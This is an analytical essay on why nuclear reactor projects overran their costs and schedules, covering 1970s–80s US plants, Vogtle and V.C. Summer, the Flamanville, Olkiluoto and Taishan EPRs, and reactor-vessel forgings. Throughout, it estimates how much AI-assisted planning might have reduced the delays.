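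The average could have hidden designs that got cheaper, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs with more than 8 gigawatts built. Costs rose for all four. The first-of-a-kind plant was the cheapest in three of the designs and among the cheapest in the fourth. Repeating a reactor design was not enough to bring costs down while so much else was changing. Plants of the same design still differed in other ways, such as their buildings and sites. Because rules also tightened as capacity grew, a negative learning rate doesn't show that builders got worse with practice.

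For one of these designs, a large Westinghouse reactor, a government database split the cost into 61 accounts. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The biggest contributors were head-office engineering and purchasing, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes. The database attributes the increase to new rules and the owners' reactions to them, along with rework, inflexible quality requirements, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale.

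Eash-Gates and colleagues also studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. Its design stayed the same from 1976 to 1987, but the amount of steel workers installed per hour fell by 40% and the amount of concrete by 50%. For 1976 to 2017, the researchers attributed about 30% of the cost increase to research and design and about 70% to changes in procedure on site. The 70% includes direct interference from safety inspection and supervision, which they put at about 30% of the total increase. Most of the rest of that 70% came from a decline in workers' performance for other reasons, such as missing materials and tools.

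That 30% covers only one building, whose direct costs were 3–4% of the plant's total, though people often quote it as regulation's share of nuclear cost growth. The Institute for Progress applies it to the increase between 1976 and 1988, but about 80% of the building's cost increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a much thicker steel shell. The researchers also had to use judgement to assign causes, and some of what they classed as research and design also served safety. We therefore can't use the figure to determine how much ratcheting added to the cost of a whole plant in the 1970s.

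### A well-run plant and a median one

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, tried to divide the responsibility more finely. They started from two cost models that an engineering firm had drawn up for the same size and type of reactor entering service in 1987. One represented a small group of the cheapest recent plants, with an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and a construction time of 72 months. The other represented median experience, at $2.53 billion and 98 months. Counting interest, the median plant cost $1.31 billion more. Forsyth and colleagues call that difference the overrun, although neither figure was an owner's forecast. They explained it as follows:

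| Mechanism | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Rework | 47.7% | 31.7% |
| Low productivity | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| Financing | 18.2% | – |
| Supply delays | 4.0% | 36.1% |

They then divided the same totals among the parties:

| Party | Share of extra cost | Share of extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 40.6% | 27.8% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% | 19.1% |
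| Regulator | 22.2% | 13.0% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% | 40.1% |

The decimal places imply more precision than the method supports, and Forsyth and colleagues describe the exercise as stylised. They set productivity at the median plant to 75% of the well-run plant's, a figure taken from a recent project, and chose scores for the skill of the designers and builders. Lowering the builders' score from 1.5 to 1.0, on a scale from 0 to 2, raises the subcontractors' share of the extra cost from 26% to 38%. They also used an interest rate of 4%, far below the rates of the 1980s. At 10%, financing makes up about 36% of the extra cost under their formula, instead of 18%.

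In the model, rework and low productivity accounted for 16.6 of the 26 extra months. Forsyth and colleagues attributed the remaining 9.4 months to late equipment, so that figure would also include any delay caused by a strike or a lawsuit.

Most of the regulator's 22% share of the cost depends on one assumption. Forsyth and colleagues attributed all rework from incomplete designs, about 17 percentage points, to the regulator, the NRC, because it often ordered design changes in that period. If the designers and managers had caused that rework instead, their share would be at least 58% and the NRC's at most 5%.

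The two starting figures are more informative than the division of blame. Both are for plants built under the same regulator, so the gap between them shows roughly how much a good team could save without any change in the rules. The well-run plant's overnight cost was about 42% lower than the median plant's, and its construction time was about 27% shorter, though it still took six years. Some of the difference was probably luck, since a plant might have had an easier site or been further along when a new rule arrived.

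### What the rules were for

The case for the new rules is that the old ones had missed serious dangers. In 1975 a seven-hour fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled critical safety systems. The NRC had general standards for fire protection but had never spelled out how to meet them. At Three Mile Island, operators could not tell how badly the fuel was damaged. Tests in the early 1970s suggested that the steam-suppression chambers at 25 plants might not withstand some accidents, and the NRC had them strengthened. Diablo Canyon would have opened with a design too weak for the earthquake that government geologists later thought possible.

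Some changes were needed only to meet commitments that utilities had already made. When the NRC ordered inspections of pipe supports in 1979, it found many that did not match the approved designs. At seven operating plants whose records GAO examined, about 35% of the costs that utilities had attributed to new requirements came from work related to complying with existing ones.

But GAO also found changes that did little good or even harm. Two utilities installed instruments to monitor a chemical used to control the reactor, at about $100,000 per plant, and the NRC later decided that the risk was not significant. A revised test for emergency diesel generators made the generators less reliable. In 1981 the NRC concluded that the pace of new requirements had created a safety problem of unknown size, with utilities putting off major maintenance to keep up. NRC staff had generally not compared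 the benefits of each change with its costs. A rule that took effect in October 1985 required them to analyse changes to plants that already had a construction permit.

### Did other countries escape?

If other countries built safe reactors without the same rise in costs, more of the American cost was avoidable. Roger Pielke argues in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the increase was a policy choice and that several countries avoided it. According to MIT's climate website, China, South Korea, India and Russia consistently build plants for less than $3,000 per kilowatt.

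The cost data are weaker than such comparisons suggest. Eash-Gates and colleagues report that independently verified figures for China, Japan and South Korea are largely missing. The Institute for Progress found that costs in most countries rose into the 1980s and then levelled off. South Korea was the only country where costs seemed to fall steadily, and its figures come from the utility without an independent audit.

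Outsiders can check construction times more easily than costs, and construction times matter more for industrial growth. China, Japan and South Korea have all built reactors faster than the global median since 1990, so long delays are not inherent in the technology. This doesn't show that regulation alone caused the American delays, because these countries also kept building reactors, often with the same firms handling design and construction.

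### Cheap engineering and the demand for it

The American record contains evidence for both sides of the argument about AI. If indirect costs caused 72% of the increase, and much of that was the work of engineers, buyers and managers, AI planning could make a large part of that work cheap. It could redesign a cable route overnight, trace every pipe and support that the new route affects, and prepare the records for the inspector. Faster answers would also save time on site. A 1980 survey of workers found that crews lost hours to waiting and redoing work. AI planning would do less to reduce the cost of temporary buildings and payroll taxes, which are also indirect costs.

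Regulators, courts and state commissions demanded much of the engineering on these reactors because they wanted evidence that a plant was safe or that its owner had spent money prudently. Opponents of Diablo Canyon contested 76 issues in 15 federal hearings. For the trial over the plant's costs, PG&E filed 9,300 pages of testimony and about 150,000 pages of documents. With AI, each side could have produced ten times as much evidence for less money, but the plant still could not have opened until people decided which evidence to accept.

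AI planning could have helped most inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). With abundant AI analysis, staff could have estimated how each proposed change would affect safety, dropped the harmful ones, and told utilities about the rest before crews poured concrete. But they would also have found more faults in existing designs, and the NRC would still have had to decide how much risk to accept in a nearly finished plant.

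## Vogtle and V.C. Summer

After the costly reactors of the 1970s and 1980s, American utilities started no new nuclear plants for about thirty years. When they tried again, new rules let a utility get a single licence to build and operate a plant, using a design that the NRC had already certified. The reactor, Westinghouse's AP1000, was also new. Its emergency cooling relies on gravity and natural circulation, so it needs fewer pumps and valves than older designs. Factories were to make much of it as modules, prefabricated sections of wall, floor and pipework that cranes lift into place.

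Utilities applied for licences to build fourteen AP1000s. They started four, two at Plant Vogtle in Georgia and two at V.C. Summer in South Carolina, and finished only the two at Vogtle.

### From contract to operation

In 2008 Georgia Power and its partners at Vogtle hired a consortium of Westinghouse and a construction firm that later became part of Chicago Bridge & Iron (CB&I). Summer's owners, South Carolina Electric & Gas and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper, hired the same consortium. Georgia Power described its contract as essentially fixed-price and paid only for completed milestones.

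Excavation at Vogtle began in 2009, and the NRC licensed both projects in early 2012. By that summer Vogtle was at least twelve months late, according to William Jacobs, who monitored construction for the Georgia Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator. His estimate included time to redo the reinforcing steel for a foundation that had not yet been poured. *Persistent and New Problems at Vogtle Nuclear Project Signal Over 12 Months* (Warren, 2012) quotes the estimate, though Warren's group was campaigning against the project.

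Workers placed the first structural concrete at both sites in March 2013. Modules then arrived late, and some needed repair or further assembly. The fixed price left Westinghouse with much of the cost, and it filed for bankruptcy in March 2017. Summer's owners stopped work on 31 July that year. At Vogtle, Georgia Power's sister company Southern Nuclear took over the project, with the engineering contractor Bechtel running construction. Unit 3, the first new reactor, entered commercial operation in July 2023, and Unit 4 followed in April 2024.

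| | Vogtle 3 and 4 | Summer 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original cost estimate | About $10 billion | $9.8 billion |
| Final cost | About $21 billion | About $9 billion spent, neither finished |
| Original opening dates | April 2016 and April 2017 | 2016 and 2018 |
| Actual opening dates | July 2023 and April 2024 | None |

The estimates and Vogtle's final cost exclude financing. They come from the Vogtle Monitoring Group's *Reasonableness and Prudence Report* (2023), which a second team of monitors wrote for the Georgia commission's staff. The $21 billion covers the costs that Vogtle's four owners shared, and also excludes property tax and replacement electricity. The $31 billion and $35 billion totals in news reports are higher mainly because they include financing. In its *Twenty-seventh Semi-annual Vogtle Construction Monitoring Report* (2022), Georgia Power expected $3.4 billion in financing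 costs for its 45.7% share.

Vogtle cost about 110% more than the original estimate and about 23% more than the $17.1 billion figure that the commission used in January 2018, when it let the project continue after the bankruptcy.

Vogtle Unit 3 opened 87 months late. The original plan allowed 60 months from first concrete to opening, so the first concrete should have been poured in about April 2011. It was poured 23 months later, and construction then took 124 months. About a quarter of the delay had therefore built up before the main construction began.

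### Building from an unfinished design

In August 2015 Summer's owners hired Bechtel to assess the project. A team of twelve spent more than five weeks on site, reading documents, interviewing managers and watching crews start their shifts. Bechtel's *V.C. Summer Nuclear Generating Station Units 2 & 3 Project Assessment Report* (2016) presents their findings. Bechtel sells construction management, so it stood to gain from finding that the project needed more of it. The consortium also withheld the commercial terms of the contract. But many of the most damaging figures came from the consortium's own records.

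Westinghouse had declared its design complete in April 2015, two years after the first concrete pour, but Bechtel estimated that 15 to 18 months of detailed design remained. More than 1,000 Westinghouse drawings had holds that impeded purchasing or construction. The released drawings were "often not constructible" and were undergoing over 600 changes a month.

These changes slowed the crews. Before starting work each day, a foreman had to collect a package of instructions. For most concrete work, the package filled three binders, each at least three inches thick. In some packages, the design changes took up twice as much space as the drawings. If anything had changed in the previous 24 hours, the foreman had to wait for an engineer to update the package. Site rules called for a new drawing after four changes, but Bechtel found one drawing with 33 changes. Crews took about an hour to start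 work in the morning.

The modules were meant to move work from the site to factories, where it is easier. But Westinghouse had not finished designing them when the owners signed the contract, and fabricators kept finding errors. The licence set tight limits on the dimensions of the assembled modules, so the separate pieces had to be even more precise. In May 2014 managers at Summer had a large module called CA20 lifted into place with as much as half of its assembly work unfinished. Seventeen months later crews were still finishing it inside the reactor complex, without the lifts, lighting and shelter of the assembly hall. Bechtel thought the managers should have left it in the hall.

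Summer was also short of experienced people. Some supervisors who had built reactors in the 1980s were now in their seventies. More than 17% of supervisors, engineers and other office staff left within a year, and almost 20% of manual workers resigned during 2015. Many people worked 58 hours a week for long periods. According to studies that Bechtel cited, after about two months a crew working such hours achieves little more than it would in a 40-hour week.

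Construction was advancing by 0.5% a month, but the schedule required 1% and would soon require 2.5% to 3%. At 0.5% a month, building each 10% of the plant would have taken 20 months.

Eash-Gates and colleagues compared work rates at Vogtle and Summer with industry guidelines. Steel installation was three to four times slower than the guidelines, and concrete eight to thirteen times slower. These figures don't distinguish unskilled work from time spent waiting for drawings, but Bechtel's observations suggest that waiting accounted for much of the gap.

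Commercial disputes made the delays worse. Bechtel believed engineers were slow to answer questions from the site mainly because of the financial arrangements between Westinghouse and CB&I. The consortium also seemed to have little financial reason to meet the owners' goals. The owners had Bechtel's draft by November 2015, but Utility Dive reported that they kept promoting the reactors as cost-effective for months after the final report. They already had a competent diagnosis, so a better one from an AI system might not have changed what they did.

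### Cables, tests and schedules at Vogtle

Most of the engineering was done when Southern Nuclear took over at Vogtle. It still finished Unit 3 twenty months after the date it had given the commission in 2018, and spent about $4 billion more than the estimate.

Electrical work caused much of the trouble. An industry standard requires builders to keep a reactor's duplicate sets of safety cables apart. The Vogtle Monitoring Group found that Southern Nuclear had not trained engineers, electricians and inspectors in the standard early enough. Separating the cables was also harder because Westinghouse had originally designed the buildings around the reactor for one with about half the power. Inspectors checked the work only after managers had counted it as finished, and then found cables that crews had to move.

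By March 2022 the number of incomplete electrical inspection reports had risen from about 20,000 to more than 25,000. One state monitor estimated that missing paperwork had delayed the reactors by several months and added around $500 million to the cost, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. American plants usually take about six months from the start of hot testing, when operators heat the reactor systems without fuel, to the start of fuel loading, but Unit 3 took eighteen.

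By the time Southern Nuclear revised its schedule in April 2019, components were also failing more than 60% of their tests. The monitors suspected that parts had deteriorated during years in storage or in the unfinished plant. Bechtel had warned of this risk at Summer, where equipment arrived long before crews could install it.

Managers then tried to save time by testing early. Crews sometimes pulled a single cable through an area so that one component could be tested, then damaged that cable when they pulled the rest. Southern Nuclear also added workers when it had only three to six weeks of work ready for them, against a target of thirteen, and many stood idle. In 2020 and 2021 crews spent about 1.3 to 1.4 hours for every hour the budget allowed for the work they completed. Between January 2021 and February 2022 the owners spent over $2.6 billion, but the estimated cost of finishing the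 project still rose by $0.2 billion.

Part of the pressure came from a schedule the monitors considered impossible. The April 2019 version assumed construction would need no rework and made no allowance for failed tests. In June 2018, the team that became the Vogtle Monitoring Group had forecast that Unit 3 would open between August and December 2022, and Unit 4 a year later, with no allowance for surprises. The team later said a normal allowance would have moved those dates to March 2023 and March 2024. Even without it, the team's forecast was much closer to the actual dates than the company's.

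That forecast weakens the monitors' own account of the overrun. Apart from the effects of COVID-19, they blamed poor management for nearly all of the extra $4 billion, and they attributed about $1.7 billion of it to missing the approved dates of November 2021 and November 2022. But they also said those dates had never been achievable. Unit 3 opened only about four months later than their own March 2023 date, and Unit 4 one month later than March 2024. The company said the pandemic caused up to four months of delay. The monitors' case is stronger for the other $2.3 billion, which they blamed on rework and inefficient labour.

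### How much the regulator delayed construction

There is dispute over whether regulation delayed the work. NRC officials Nist and Lopez-Santiago (2024) concluded in *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* that the agency had not unnecessarily delayed construction. The NRC cleared Unit 3 for fuel loading five days after the owner reported meeting the last acceptance criterion, and took eight days for Unit 4. Finished plants had waited far longer in the 1980s.

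In the earlier era, new rules had forced builders to change their designs. At Vogtle and Summer, builders who changed a certified design often had to request a licence amendment. The NRC approved 195 amendments for Vogtle. The average review grew from 164 days in 2013 to 250 in 2016. Managers then set targets, and reviews became faster. In most cases the NRC approved an amendment by the date the owner had requested. This is limited evidence that reviews didn't delay the work, because an owner who expects an eight-month review will plan the work and choose the requested date to allow for it.

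Nist and Lopez-Santiago also describe requirements that did little for safety. One test required nitrogen, and the owner needed an amendment to use compressed air, which was just as suitable. Some amendments only corrected a bibliography. A batch of protective coating had a density of 99.88 pounds per cubic foot against a minimum of 100, and the owner had to write a report justifying its use.

The industry's complaint is partly about an earlier period. *Part 52 Construction Lessons Learned* (Nichol, 2022), a presentation for the industry's trade association, listed an 11-month delay in approving the design, an 8-month delay in granting the construction licence, and a redesign to withstand the impact of an aircraft. Georgia Power blamed licensing delays after the 2011 Fukushima accident and strict application of the new process. It also acknowledged that poor workmanship had led to rework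 and closer oversight.

The two accounts are compatible. If the approval delays did not overlap, they would explain 19 of the 23 months that Vogtle lost before first concrete. Nist and Lopez-Santiago assessed oversight during construction, when the other 64 months of delay accumulated. Licence amendments probably caused some of that later delay, but much less than the cables, failed tests and design changes did. The NRC's inspectors spent 143,000 hours on Vogtle. At roughly $300 an hour, that comes to $43 million, or 0.2% of the construction cost, although the owners spent much more preparing for inspections.

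### Was it because they were the first?

China began building four AP1000s, at Sanmen and Haiyang, between 2009 and 2010, before work began on the American ones. Its workers and suppliers had been building other reactors continuously. Even so, supporters of the AP1000 often say that Vogtle was expensive because it was the first of its kind, and that later plants will be cheaper and faster.

The first Chinese unit took 113 months from first concrete to commercial operation, and the other three took about 103 to 109. All four opened years late. The reactor coolant pumps failed during testing and needed redesign, and the government waited about ten months after hot testing before allowing the first unit to load fuel. The crews were experienced, so the new design must explain a good part of the delay. Vogtle's two reactors took 124 and 125 months, only one to two years longer than the Chinese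 units.

Lessons from an earlier plant help much less when the next one is already under construction, so the American builders could have learned more from the Chinese plants if those had been further ahead. In late 2015 Westinghouse was still revising two kinds of floor module for Summer because of problems installing them in China, and Summer's crews urgently needed the new drawings.

Unit 4's record only partly supports the first-of-a-kind explanation. Counting from first concrete, it took as long to build as Unit 3, though the two shared a workforce and managers may have moved people to the unit closer to completion. Unit 4 did go faster near the end, moving from hot testing to fuel loading in about five months, compared with eighteen for Unit 3. Inspections to check that it met its licence took 32% fewer hours than the NRC had planned, whereas Unit 3's had taken 29% more.

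Some of that improvement came from knowledge that could be gained only by building a unit. In early 2023 Unit 3 needed urgent licence changes to repair leaks and vibrating pipes without first cooling the reactor, because its operating rules were written for fuel that had already run at full power. Southern Nuclear requested suitable rules for Unit 4 in advance. But the cable standard was decades old, and delaying inspections would have been a mistake on any plant, so the term "first-of-a-kind" can misleadingly make errors like these sound unavoidable.

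### What AI planning could have changed in 2009

Several of the main causes combined more than one kind of problem:

| Cause | Main kind | What complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished design | Planning error | The owners and contractor chose to start anyway |
| Defective modules | Planning error | Some workshops lacked experience |
| Licence amendments | Human decision or consent | Design errors triggered many of them |
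| Inexperienced workforce | Physical limit | Earlier training would have helped |
| Staff turnover | Human decision or consent | Bad planning led to exhausting hours |
| Failed component tests | Information gap | Better storage would have prevented some |
| Electrical rework and missing records | Planning error | Few people knew the standard well |
| Unrealistic schedules | Human decision or consent | They also rested on bad estimates |

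The obvious use for AI planning would have been to finish the design before construction began. But the consortium had a reason not to wait, because its contracts paid it for completing milestones. Federal tax credits originally went only to reactors that opened before 2021, and a 2009 Georgia law let the utility charge customers for financing costs during construction. Because engineering was slow and expensive, these were good reasons to start building before the drawings were ready.

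Cheap AI engineering would have changed that choice. Almost five years passed between the 2008 contracts and first concrete. AI systems could have used that time to produce detailed drawings, check them for clashes and simulate the assembly of each module, without delaying any milestones. A fixed-price contractor would also have benefited. Suppliers would still have had to provide accurate details of their equipment, and the design would still have changed when regulators required protection against aircraft. AI could have redrawn the affected parts quickly, but the NRC would still have had to approve them.

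During construction, AI could have kept every drawing current, so foremen would not have needed binders of pending changes. It could also have matched deliveries to the real schedule and flagged each cable that ran too close to another. The clearest potential saving was in the eighteen months between hot testing and fuel loading at Unit 3. Correct installation and prompt inspection might have shortened that period by up to a year, minus any delay caused by faulty parts.

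Thirty years of lost experience would have been much harder to replace. AI could have designed the training and guided each task, but welders and electricians would still have needed practice, and somebody had to run the new coolant pumps to find out that they failed. Forgings for the largest components were also scarce, which limited how fast the reactors could be built.

Accurate forecasts could have prevented the project. The Vogtle Monitoring Group judged that a gas-fired plant would have been much cheaper over its lifetime. Georgia's regulators approved continued construction after comparing the remaining cost of Vogtle with the full cost of a new gas plant. That comparison increasingly favoured Vogtle as the owners spent more. An accurate estimate in 2009 would have come before most of that spending.

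### The next AP1000s

Santee Cooper now hopes to have the Summer reactors finished. In October 2025 it chose Brookfield, an investment company that co-owns Westinghouse, as its prospective partner, and in December its board approved preliminary terms. The terms allowed up to two years of study before a final decision to build, so work in 2026 has focused on inspecting the site and estimating costs. The NRC terminated the old licences in 2019, and the stored equipment needs checking. The federal government agreed in October 2025 to support at least $80 billion of new Westinghouse reactors, and it wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030.

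These projects can start with a complete design and two working American examples. Chinese builders began more units of the same type in 2022 and planned to finish them in about five years, half the time Vogtle took. An American owner would also need experienced workers to match that pace, and many of those who learned the job at Vogtle left when construction ended in 2024.

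## Flamanville 3 and the same reactor in Finland and China

The EPR, the type of reactor at Flamanville, took almost twice as long to build in Europe as in China, whereas the AP1000 took only one to two years longer in Georgia than in China. Comparing the EPR projects is therefore a better test of how much construction time the design itself required.

Framatome of France, later part of Areva, and Siemens of Germany began designing the EPR in 1989. Builders have finished one at Olkiluoto in Finland, one at Flamanville in France and two at Taishan in China. EDF is building two more at Hinkley Point in south-west England.

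| Reactor | First concrete | Planned months | Actual months | Planned cost | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olkiluoto 3 | October 2005 | 48 | 210 | €2.3 billion | €9.6 billion |
| Flamanville 3 | December 2007 | 54 | 216 | €3.8 billion | €13.2 billion |
| Taishan 1 | October 2009 | 52 | 110 | 60 billion yuan for both units | 95 billion yuan for both units |
| Taishan 2 | April 2010 | 52 | 113 | As above | As above |
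| Hinkley Point C, first unit | – | 78 | 120 to 144 (forecast) | £21.5–22.5 billion for both units | £31–34 billion for both units (forecast) |

The figures come from the Cour des comptes and from Folz (2019), *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville*, an audit that EDF's chairman commissioned. Months are counted from first concrete to commercial operation, except that the count for Flamanville ends at full power and the count for Hinkley Point starts at the completion of the reactor's foundation slab. Costs exclude interest. Those for Flamanville and Hinkley Point are in 2015 prices, and the others are not adjusted for inflation. The Hinkley Point forecasts date from January 2024. The planned cost of Hinkley Point dates from 2019, three years after EDF decided to build, so the table understates the overrun.

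Including interest and other expenses, Flamanville cost €22.6 billion in 2023 prices according to EDF, and €23.7 billion according to the Cour des comptes, which counted more expenses. The two Taishan reactors together cost about €12.4 billion at the October 2019 exchange rate, less than the construction cost of Flamanville alone.

### What went wrong at Flamanville

EDF based its estimate on its previous reactor design, the N4. According to a 2020 Cour des comptes report, the EPR needed 1.8 times as much concrete and 3.5 times as much steel as an N4, in buildings only 1.1 times as large. Designers had shrunk the buildings in the late 1990s to save money, which left crews less room to install pipes and cables. The 54-month schedule also didn't reflect EDF's experience. The first N4 had taken 142 months just to get from first concrete to fuel loading, and the last had taken 98.

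The design was far from ready when construction began. EDF expected the project to need 5 million hours of engineering, with 2 million (40%) done by first concrete. It eventually needed about 22 million, so those 2 million were only 9% of the total. The design was probably somewhat more than 9% complete, because some of the later hours went on correcting earlier work. Engineers made about 4,500 changes during construction and had to produce eight successive versions of the whole design to keep the changes consistent. Folz thought a well-prepared project should need three at most.

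Until 2015, everyone who led the project also had another job. EDF did not share a schedule with its contractors. It could not use its digital model of the plant to check fully whether crews would be able to install the mechanical and electrical equipment. To simplify supervision, EDF had cut the number of contracts to about 150, from more than 500 for an N4 plant. The large contractors then had to manage subcontractors and engineering in fields that some of them did not know well.

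Many of the people involved were also out of practice. EDF had not started building a reactor for sixteen years. Its design offices issued specifications that nobody could meet, such as the original flatness tolerances for the foundation slab and the steel lining of the reactor building. At an Areva factory that had been short of work for years, 80% of the welds attaching fittings to the reactor vessel's lid were defective, and repairs lasted until 2015. Inspectors had lost skills too. They approved the brackets for the reactor building's main crane, but the brackets were later found to have so many bad welds that another firm had to make new ones, which caused a delay of more than a year.

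EDF tried to divide the overrun by cause, using its cost estimate of 2015. Combining its separate figures for contracts and engineering gives roughly:

| Cause | Share of extra cost |
|---|---|
| Larger quantities and added work | 33% |
| Mishaps and first-of-a-kind difficulties | 31% |
| Delay | 22% |
| New regulatory requirements | 14% |

Folz called the division imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. Delay results from the other three causes, and the regulatory share covers only requirements that EDF could not have known about or costed at the start. The most expensive of these came from a 2005 order on nuclear pressure equipment. Manufacturers and the safety authority spent years disagreeing about what the order meant while factories were already making the parts.

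### The steam-line welds

The worst late delay came from the welds on the main steam lines, four pipes that carry steam towards the turbine. EDF chose an approach called break exclusion, which meant building the pipes to such a high standard that it could treat a rupture as extremely improbable and avoid long, expensive studies of its effects. One requirement was that the weld metal absorb at least 100 joules on average in an impact test at 0°C. At Olkiluoto, Areva did not use break exclusion for its steam lines and installed restraints to limit the movement of a broken pipe.

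Areva's 2008 contract with the welding firms did not explain what break exclusion required. In October 2013 a subcontractor found that a test weld was less tough than even the ordinary construction code required. EDF and Areva recognised in July 2015 that the welds where the pipes pass through the reactor building's wall also failed the break-exclusion standard. By then the factory had finished those sections and crews had begun installing them.

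Work stopped in August 2015 and resumed in November. EDF and Areva recommended tougher welding methods but still did not put the standard into the contract, and the welds that crews then made on site also fell short of it. EDF did not tell the safety authority until 2017. It denied hiding the problem and said its project managers had failed to tell the staff who dealt with the authority. In 2018, ultrasonic tests found more defects, which earlier inspections had missed.

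EDF agreed to repair about fifty welds. Eight others, inside the passages through the wall, were harder to reach. EDF first argued that these eight were strong enough without repair, then asked to delay repairing them until around 2024, after the reactor's planned start. The authority refused the delay on 19 June 2019.

By October 2019 EDF had chosen to repair the welds with remote-controlled robots working inside the pipes. Westinghouse already used such robots, and the Cour des comptes criticised EDF for not considering them until it had run out of alternatives. The repairs cost about €1.5 billion in 2015 prices. The order to make them came in June 2019 and EDF began loading fuel in May 2024, so designing, approving and carrying them out took less than five years. If the robotic work started at the end of 2020, as EDF had planned, the welding and final checks took at most about three and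 a half years.

In 2008, AI planning could have found the missing requirement by comparing the welding contract with the safety case. Adding it would have taken a new clause, although the welders might still have struggled to meet the standard. The Cour des comptes believed that only one group of firms in France could do this work. In 2015, EDF already knew enough to stop and repair the welds. The reactor was still three years from its planned fuel loading, so the repairs could have run alongside other work.

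### Why Taishan was faster

Chinese firms had been building reactors continuously for about twenty years and were working on several other sites. They could bring in many workers quickly, and their pool of qualified welders had grown while France's had shrunk.

Taishan's managers and many of its engineers worked on site from the start, and the leading managers stayed until the end. Folz thought this had probably sped up decisions. At Flamanville, questions went to engineering offices elsewhere, and EDF moved people to the site too late. AI planning could have made up for much of that distance by answering technical questions quickly, if someone on site had the authority to act on the answers.

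Taishan also had a better site, with ample room for workshops and storage, whereas Flamanville's builders worked at the foot of a cliff beside two operating reactors. Building two units together at Taishan let crews take parts from the second when something on the first needed replacing.

Taishan started four years after Olkiluoto and nearly two after Flamanville, and its builders had more advanced drawings and a record of early mistakes to avoid. Flamanville had also started two years after Olkiluoto, but its builders learned little from the Finnish project because EDF and Areva were competing for export orders and Areva moved many of the engineers on their joint team to Finland.

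Construction at Hinkley Point started after the EPRs in France, Finland and China, yet its first unit is still likely to take 10 to 12 years from the completion of its foundation slab. The Cour des comptes attributes the delays to the pandemic, changes required by the British regulator, larger quantities of steel, and lower productivity linked to Brexit. EDF also lengthened the schedule for mechanical and electrical work after seeing how long it took at other EPRs. Lessons from earlier sites made the forecast more realistic, but they have not brought European construction times down to Chinese ones.

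Regulation probably explains part of the difference, but the evidence is limited. Olkiluoto and Flamanville took almost equally long under different national regulators, so French rules alone can't be the main cause. But the Finnish, French and British regulators jointly demanded changes to the EPR's control system in 2009 because its safety functions were not independent enough of normal operation. Folz does not mention regulation among his reasons for Taishan's speed.

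Chinese data are also less open. The construction times are fairly reliable, since EDF owns 30% of the plant and outsiders can see when a reactor connects to the grid. Information about later problems has been harder to get, even for EDF. Taishan 1 shut down in July 2021 for a year because of damaged fuel, and its output stayed low through 2023. The Cour des comptes points to a possible flaw in the design of the vessel's base, which would affect other EPRs too, so hasty construction may not be the cause.

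### How much of the gap was planning

Builders finished the EPR at Taishan 1 in about 110 months. The physical minimum is probably lower, because that project ran about five years late. Flamanville 3 took 106 months longer than Taishan 1 with the same reactor design, so the design can't account for the difference.

Specific problems account for some of the delay at Flamanville 3. Folz attributes about 3 months to problems with the foundation slab, 11 to the steel lining and its pipe welds, 4 or 5 to a fatal accident and the safety rules that followed, and at least 12 to the crane brackets. The order to repair the eight steam-line welds pushed the forecast for fuel loading back three years, from late 2019 to late 2022. These delays add up to about 66 months if none overlapped.

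Better planning might have prevented much of the delay from the slab, the lining and the steam lines, which together account for about 50 months, although poor workmanship caused some of that delay. Planning would have helped much less with the crane brackets, which needed better welders and inspectors. The 4,500 design changes also caused delay, but Folz does not say how much. Planning could therefore plausibly have closed half of the gap with Taishan, and perhaps more, but a French workforce with AI planning would still have had less practice than a Chinese one.

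### Start-up and the next design

Even after fuel loading began, Flamanville 3 took 19 months to reach full power, whereas the two Taishan reactors took eight and five months from fuel loading to commercial operation. The French safety authority, now called ASNR, authorised EDF to go above 80% power in December 2025, and the reactor reached full power on 14 December. ASNR judged that the start-up tests were well conducted but found organisational weaknesses in how EDF ran the reactor.

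EDF stopped the reactor again for checks in July 2026, one of several stops since start-up, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire français : l'EPR de Flamanville mis à l'arrêt pour "contrôles"* (2026). According to the same article, the long shutdown to replace the vessel's lid, whose steel has a carbon fault, was due to begin on 26 September.

EDF has simplified the successor, the EPR2, which has one containment wall instead of two, three sets of safety systems instead of four, and 40% fewer types of pipe. EDF also did far more engineering in advance. By the end of 2023, nearly five years before it planned to pour the first concrete, it had spent 10.5 million hours on engineering and management.

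Even so, the auditors did not consider the design ready. It had entered the detailed phase only in July 2024. In January 2025 the Cour des comptes described the industry as "far from ready", in the translation by World Nuclear News in *French auditor warns of challenges to EPR2 programme*. The court advised EDF to delay the final investment decision until it had secured financing and the detailed design was on course for first concrete. EDF had also not yet turned its break-exclusion standard into specifications for every supplier involved, the step that had gone wrong at Flamanville. By October 2026 a new review had found the programme on track, and a final decision was due by the end of the year, according to Deye (2026), in *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie*.

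Under its schedule from late 2023, EDF would begin pouring nuclear concrete for the first EPR2 in September 2028 and commission the reactor in July 2038, 118 months later. That is more than twice the original forecast for Flamanville and slightly longer than Taishan took.

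## Heavy components that few factories can make

A reactor vessel, the thick steel container around the nuclear fuel, is a long-lead component, which owners must order years before crews install it. Framatome, which makes the main components of the EPR2 reactor, began forging steel for the first reactors in July 2022, according to its *EPR2 Program*, although EDF was not due to decide whether to build them until the end of 2026. Late equipment accounted for 36% of the extra construction time in Forsyth and colleagues' model of American reactors. Buyers of gas turbines and large transformers now face long queues too.

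### From ingot to reactor vessel

The vessel for the second reactor at Hinkley Point C is 13 metres long and weighs 500 tonnes, according to World Nuclear News' *Reactor vessel completed for Hinkley Point C's second unit*. Manufacturers weld such vessels together from several forgings, and the largest forgings start as ingots of 500 to 600 tonnes.

The Japan Times' *Maker of largest ingots has market lock* (2008) describes how Japan Steel Works makes its largest ingots. Workers melt scrap in an electric furnace, fill five ladles with 120 tonnes of steel each, and pour all of it into one mould. The ingot is over four metres wide and takes a day or more to solidify. Over the next three weeks, workers press it five times, reheating it between pressings, until they have a tube with walls 30 centimetres thick. The pressing makes the steel uniformly strong.

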